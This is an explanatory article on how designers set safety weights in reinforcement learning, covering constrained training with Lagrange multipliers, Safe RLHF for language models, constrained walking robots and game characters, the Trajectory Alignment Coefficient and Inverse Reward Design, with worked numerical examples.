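Because Tesla disclosed its list of conditions, anyone who reads it can argue that 5.6 mph is too fast, or that the rule relies too much on detecting cyclists. Waymo's statement that its cars had the wrong priorities gives outsiders much less to examine. When its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, nobody outside the company could tell whether the summer update had changed the priority too little or the cars had failed to recognise the closures.

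Knox and colleagues want researchers to publish their full reward function and the reasons for it. The argument is stronger for cars on public roads, because the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to the trade-off. A regulator that knew the old and new settings could also check whether a remedy addressed the fault without waiting for more incidents.

Companies have plausible reasons to object to disclosing their settings, although they don't state them in these filings. Competitors could copy settings that took years of testing. Lawyers could present a collision penalty to a jury as the price the company put on a life. Other drivers might exploit a car if they knew exactly when it would yield. Settings can also be misleading on their own. Waymo's rule about blocking buses became dangerous because of a change to the prediction software, which a list of settings would not have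 revealed.

The last objection is a reason to disclose more context, such as how the car behaves at several values of a setting. Companies could give the most sensitive details to investigators in confidence. US law already provides some protection against lawsuits by barring the use of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages.

A company could also argue that the public should judge its cars by their results. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. If that figure is right, it matters more to most people than any individual weight. But an overall crash rate may not reveal a fault in an uncommon situation, and the school-bus fault had caused no known collisions when Waymo issued its recall.

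## What can replace tuning a safety weight by hand?

Designers can state a limit on harm and let the training algorithm find the weight that meets it. Researchers have used this method, called constrained training, on language models, walking robots and game characters. People still have to decide how to measure harm and how much of it to allow. Designers who want to keep a weighted sum can check it against an expert's ranking of behaviour, learn the weights from such rankings, or build a system that treats the written reward only as a clue to what they want. (Having a language model write the reward just changes who picks the number.)

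### From a weight to a limit

Constrained training keeps harm out of the reward. It measures the task return and the harm separately, and solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return, J_C is its expected cost (such as bumps per trip), and d is the cost limit. Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number, so a common approach combines the two into a formula called the Lagrangian:

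L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ does the job of a penalty weight, but it changes during training. After each round, the algorithm measures the cost and applies

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. Too much harm raises λ, so the next policy is more careful. When the policy is within the limit, λ falls and the policy can put more effort into the task.

In the delivery example, the market route earned 90 before any collision penalty and caused 0.2 bumps per trip, while the canal route earned 75 and caused 0.05. Suppose the company allows 0.1 bumps per trip, λ starts at 50, α is 400, and the robot learns the best route for the current λ before each update:

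| Update | λ before | Route learned | Bumps per trip | Over or under the limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Market | 0.2 | +0.1 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | Market | 0.2 | +0.1 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | Canal | 0.05 | −0.05 | 110 |

A fourth update brings λ back to 90, the robot returns to the market, and the cycle repeats. The robot learns the canal route twice as often as the market route, which averages exactly 0.1 bumps. But if training stops on a market round, the finished robot will cause twice the permitted harm. A smaller step size makes λ swing less, but the robot still changes route whenever λ crosses 100. The best policy under this limit picks the market at random on one trip in three and earns 80 per trip, compared with 75 for always taking the canal.

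The weight is now an output, so nobody had to decide that a bump is worth 100 metres of progress. λ hovers around that value, but it still depends on the limit. Any limit between 0.05 and 0.2 bumps leads to a λ of about 100, while a limit just below 0.05 leads to about 1,500, because the robot then has to spend some trips at the depot. A manager who tightened the limit from 0.06 to 0.04 would increase the weight on a bump fifteenfold, and would notice only by looking at λ.

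So designers no longer choose the safety weight, but they still choose the cost measure, the limit and the step size. A constraint can't fix a bad cost measure. If the company counts complaints instead of bumps, the algorithm will keep complaints below the limit, but not necessarily bumps. The advantage of a limit is that it has units, so an insurer or a regulator can argue about 0.1 bumps per trip much more easily than about a weight of 100.

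Rare harms cause the same problem here as they do with very large collision penalties, because most batches of training data contain no collision. If the limit is one collision per 800,000 km and each batch covers 8,000 km, a car exactly at the limit has a collision in about one batch in 100. λ falls slightly after each batch without a collision and rises by 99 times as much after a batch with one.

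### Language models: a moving weight against seven fixed ones

In 2023 researchers at Peking University applied the method to language models in *Safe RLHF*, starting with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers ranked its answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The workers agreed with each other slightly more often on the separate rankings (69% of the time for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when they gave a single overall ranking (62%).

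The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. A cost above zero means that the cost model considers an answer harmful. The multiplier followed a slightly different rule from the robot's:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

The logarithm keeps λ above zero. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, λ rises to 1.08.

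For comparison, the team trained models with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but their gains were smaller than those from the moving multiplier.

This is good evidence that the multiplier removed the need to search for a weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could have matched it. In theory, a policy that is optimal under a limit is also optimal under a fixed weight equal to the final λ, and the team tested no fixed weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. A weight that changes during training might also help by changing what the model learns early on. A finer sweep of fixed weights could have tested this.

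Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human ratings, people would prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These improvements can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the team also collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added questions designed to provoke harmful answers.

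The limit on average cost also changed between rounds, from 0 in the first to −3 in the next two, and the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.04. The cost model estimates a 50% chance that an answer is harmful at a cost of 0, and about a 5% chance at −3. Moving the limit from 0 to −3 was therefore a substantial judgement about safety, and so was the definition of harm. Workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which ranged from terrorism to controversial political topics.

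#### What an average can hide

The team originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they applied the limit to the average instead. Very safe answers can then offset dangerous ones. If nine answers each have a cost of −4 and the tenth has a cost of +6, the average is −3 and the model meets the limit, even though the cost model gives the tenth answer a more than 99% probability of being harmful. The cost model also makes mistakes. In the second and third rounds, it correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

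*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three successors that change the constraint or how training enforces it. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the constraint on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) uses supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes its answer. A developer could then adjust the trade-off without retraining, but would still have to choose it.

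*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original multiplier rule to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a limit but enforces it with a fixed penalty. This avoids a multiplier that changes during training, though someone again has to choose a number.

### Walking robots with three rewards and eleven limits

For walking robots, constraints are attractive mainly because they need less tuning. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained seven simulated robots, from an 11 kg quadruped to a 135 kg humanoid. They used only three reward terms, for following commands, keeping torque low and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints covered everything else, including joint limits, body contact, foot slip and gait.

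Most of the safety constraints limit how often something happens. For example, the robot's body may touch the terrain in at most 2.5% of time steps. Kim and colleagues would have preferred a limit of zero for such events, but a policy that acts partly at random can hardly ever satisfy it. A limit of 2.5% allows 1.5 seconds of contact per minute, and a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

They avoided Lagrange multipliers, which they describe as sensitive to their settings and often unstable in training. They instead maximised

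J_R + Σ log(d_k − J_k)/t

where J_k is the cost for constraint k, d_k is its limit and t sets how sharply the penalty rises. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a cost approaches its limit. Each cost in effect has a weight of 1/(t × the remaining gap). With t at 100, the weight is 0.1 when the gap is 0.1 and 1 when the gap is 0.01, so a robot far from a limit can almost ignore it. The formula doesn't work for a robot that is already over a limit, as untrained robots usually are. The algorithm therefore sets a temporary limit just above the robot's current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

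Every simulated robot met its limits. Kim and colleagues also recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by one real quadruped. Its joints were outside their permitted position, speed and torque ranges 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, respectively, and the limit for each was 2.5%.

#### Nine rounds of tuning or three

Kim and colleagues illustrate how constraints reduce tuning with the example of a simulated robot that scraped its body on the ground, slipped and used the wrong gait. With penalties, the engineer raises both the contact weight and the slip weight from 1 to 100 to 10,000, then lowers the slip weight to 1,000 because the highest value made the robot worse at its task. With constraints, the engineer sets each limit once.

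| | Penalties | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 9 | 3 |
| Reward for speed | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Foot slip (metres per second) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mismatch with the desired gait | 3% | 2.4% |

They wrote both halves of this scenario themselves, so it shows how constraints can save work but doesn't measure how much work a typical engineer would save. An engineer who started from a published reward might need far fewer than nine rounds.

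A comparison between robots is more convincing. The team took a 12-term reward carefully tuned for one quadruped and used it on another that weighed twice as much, and the second robot followed commands poorly. The version with constraints transferred well, probably because "stay within this joint's range" means the same on both robots, while the size of a torque or contact penalty depends on the robot's weight and shape.

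The team still tuned the torque weight by hand, finding it by trial and error for the first robot and adjusting it for the others. The weights varied thirtyfold before an automatic correction for mass. The constraint method also has its own settings, including t and the looseness of the temporary limits. Unwanted body movement had a limit of 0.35, but it reached 0.45 when t was ten times larger and 0.44 when the temporary limits were ten times looser. When t was ten times smaller, the robot met every limit easily but followed commands less well. The same pair of settings worked for all seven robots, leaving much less to tune than a dozen weights.

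When a robot breaks a limit, *CaT* makes the episode more likely to end, which would take away the robot's future reward. This method earned more reward and kept torque within its limit more often than a penalty-based method did. When the limits were strictly enforced instead, the robot failed to learn because it could not explore.

*CaT* also trained agile walking policies with the task itself written as constraints, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) likewise trained robots without a conventional reward function. Designers who do this must decide what performance is good enough, instead of weighing the task against safety.

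### Game characters that follow house rules

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured how quickly hand-set weights become unmanageable. They did the work at the game company Ubisoft, where designers might want a character to reach a goal while following several rules. Their character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

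In one study, researchers tried seven penalty weights for each rule, in every combination. With only the marker rule, all seven weights produced characters that obeyed it, and many also reached the goal efficiently. With the marker and lava rules, 2 of the 49 combinations worked, and with all three rules, none of the 343 did. Finer steps might have found a working combination, but the results show why a designer who adds a third safety term may have to retune the first two.

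Roy and colleagues replaced the penalties with limits on how often each behaviour occurs. A designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time" without any training runs. They say that researchers in earlier work on constrained training first had to train an unconstrained policy to find a realistic range of costs.

Training a character with five constraints took 10 million steps. The team ran this training five times, for a total of 50 million steps, not counting any training needed to develop the method. The failed search over three penalties took about a billion steps. The method also worked with four constraints in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground.

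#### When the multiplier runs away

The method can also fail when a limit is impossible to meet. In one test, the team deliberately set a rule that the character must never touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing, training became unstable and performance collapsed. Performance did not recover when the team replaced the rule with a feasible one. A limit that is feasible but takes a long time to learn could cause the same problem.

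One way to keep any weight from growing without bound is to rescale the weights on the task and the constraints so that they always add up to 1. However, several unmet constraints can then leave almost no weight for the task. In one experiment, a character trained with five constraints at once obeyed them all but never learned to reach its goal.

The team fixed this by adding another constraint, that the character must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the character fell short of that rate, the weight on the task rose along with the other multipliers. A designer who uses this method no longer sets penalty weights, but must state the rules and a success rate and check that they are compatible.

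In all these experiments, the agent could break a limit during training, because the algorithm detects that a policy is too harmful by measuring the harm it does. That is acceptable in a simulator, but an engineer training a physical robot around people would need some other protection.

### Checking a weighted sum against an expert

Many designers will keep using weighted sums, since most software expects them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, lets them test a reward without training a policy. An expert ranks examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

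(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the expert rates as equal. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. An expert would probably prefer the parked car. The expert's ranking of the four cases would then match the reward's on five of the six pairs and differ on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

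A reward function can get a perfect coefficient and still penalise crashes too lightly. Changing the crash score to −91 would raise the coefficient to 1, but the reward would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashes on 9% of its trips. The coefficient can show that a reward tolerates too much risk only if the examples include that level of risk, so a designer who cares about one crash in 100,000 trips needs to include that case among the examples the expert judges.

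#### Two studies with 11 practitioners

In the first study (2025), the practitioners each chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the coefficient, and with the coefficient plus a chart of the two rankings.

| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
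| Coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

People also took 40% to 50% less time on average with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the examples. The study used the task metric as its "expert", and the same metric determined which reward was better, so the coefficient came close to giving people the right answer. Real experts make mistakes and disagree with each other.

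In the second study, the Lunar Lander experiment by Muslimani and colleagues (2026), five people set their weights without seeing the coefficient and six saw it after every change.

| | Without coefficient | With coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

Both groups could see how their weights scored every pair of clips, so the coefficient added only a summary of the agreement. The gain in landings is surprisingly large for such a small addition, but it is also uncertain. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but probably would not be in a stricter two-sided test. In the group with the coefficient, three people's rewards produced near-perfect landing rates, while the other three people's rewards produced rates of 60%, 17% and 0%.

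The coefficient didn't reliably predict how well individual rewards would work either. One person's reward scored 0.68 but never produced a landing on the pad, while another's scored 0.62 and produced one every time. Matching an expert's judgment of finished attempts doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn from the reward, so a designer would still need to train a policy with the reward before relying on it.

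#### Letting comparisons set the collision weight

People still made dozens of adjustments, so Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm find weights that maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Gran Turismo 7, experts ranked recorded races from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The algorithm learned the weights for overtaking and collisions and did not change the others.

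When a method learned the reward from a preference for timid driving, it set the collision weight to 2.4, compared with 0.5 in the hand-set reward. The resulting agents hit other cars less often and finished further back. When the method learned from a preference for aggressive driving, the weight fell almost to zero.

The usual method for fitting a reward to preferences gave a collision weight of only 0.8 from the same comparisons, so the choice of fitting method changed a safety term threefold. The engineer no longer picks the collision weight directly, but people still pick the clips, rank them, and choose how to turn the rankings into numbers.

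### Treating the written reward as a clue

The methods so far try to produce a better reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the designer will get it partly wrong, and change how the system interprets it. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence about others. The method assumes that

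P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β·V)

V measures how well the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training setting scores under the true reward. β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training remain about equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote down.

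Suppose the delivery robot's designer set the collision weight to 200, saw the robot take the canal and was satisfied. Any weight between 100 and 1,500 would have led to the same route, so the robot should treat 200 as evidence for that whole range. In a new city, it has to choose between a busy street, which earns 90 before the collision penalty and causes 0.1 bumps per trip, and a quiet one, which earns 60 and causes 0.01:

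| Possible collision weight | Busy street | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 59 |
| 200 | 70 | 58 |
| 1,500 | −60 | 45 |

A robot that uses the written weight as given chooses the busy street. A robot that considers every weight in the range and picks the route with the best worst case chooses the quiet street, because the designer might care a great deal about bumps. In the original city, the canal scores best under every weight in the range, so both robots choose it.

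Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated grids. A designer wrote a reward for a world with dirt paths and grass, and the robot then entered a world with lava. A robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava because the reward didn't penalise it, while a robot using the cautious method went around. They report that the method substantially outperformed literal interpretation, including in tests where the robot had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings.

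With this method, the designer doesn't have to anticipate every hazard or find an exact weight, but someone still has to define the set of possible true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for example, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-written or previously learned features. If none of those features responds to a new hazard, the method won't make the robot more cautious around it.

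Someone also has to choose how cautious the robot should be. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, such as maximising the worst-case reward at each step or over a whole trip, or comparing each situation with a familiar baseline. A robot that always plans for the worst might avoid both lava and a freshly painted cycle lane because it has seen neither before. If the company responds by making the robot less cautious, it is again using a number in a settings file to trade safety against deliveries.
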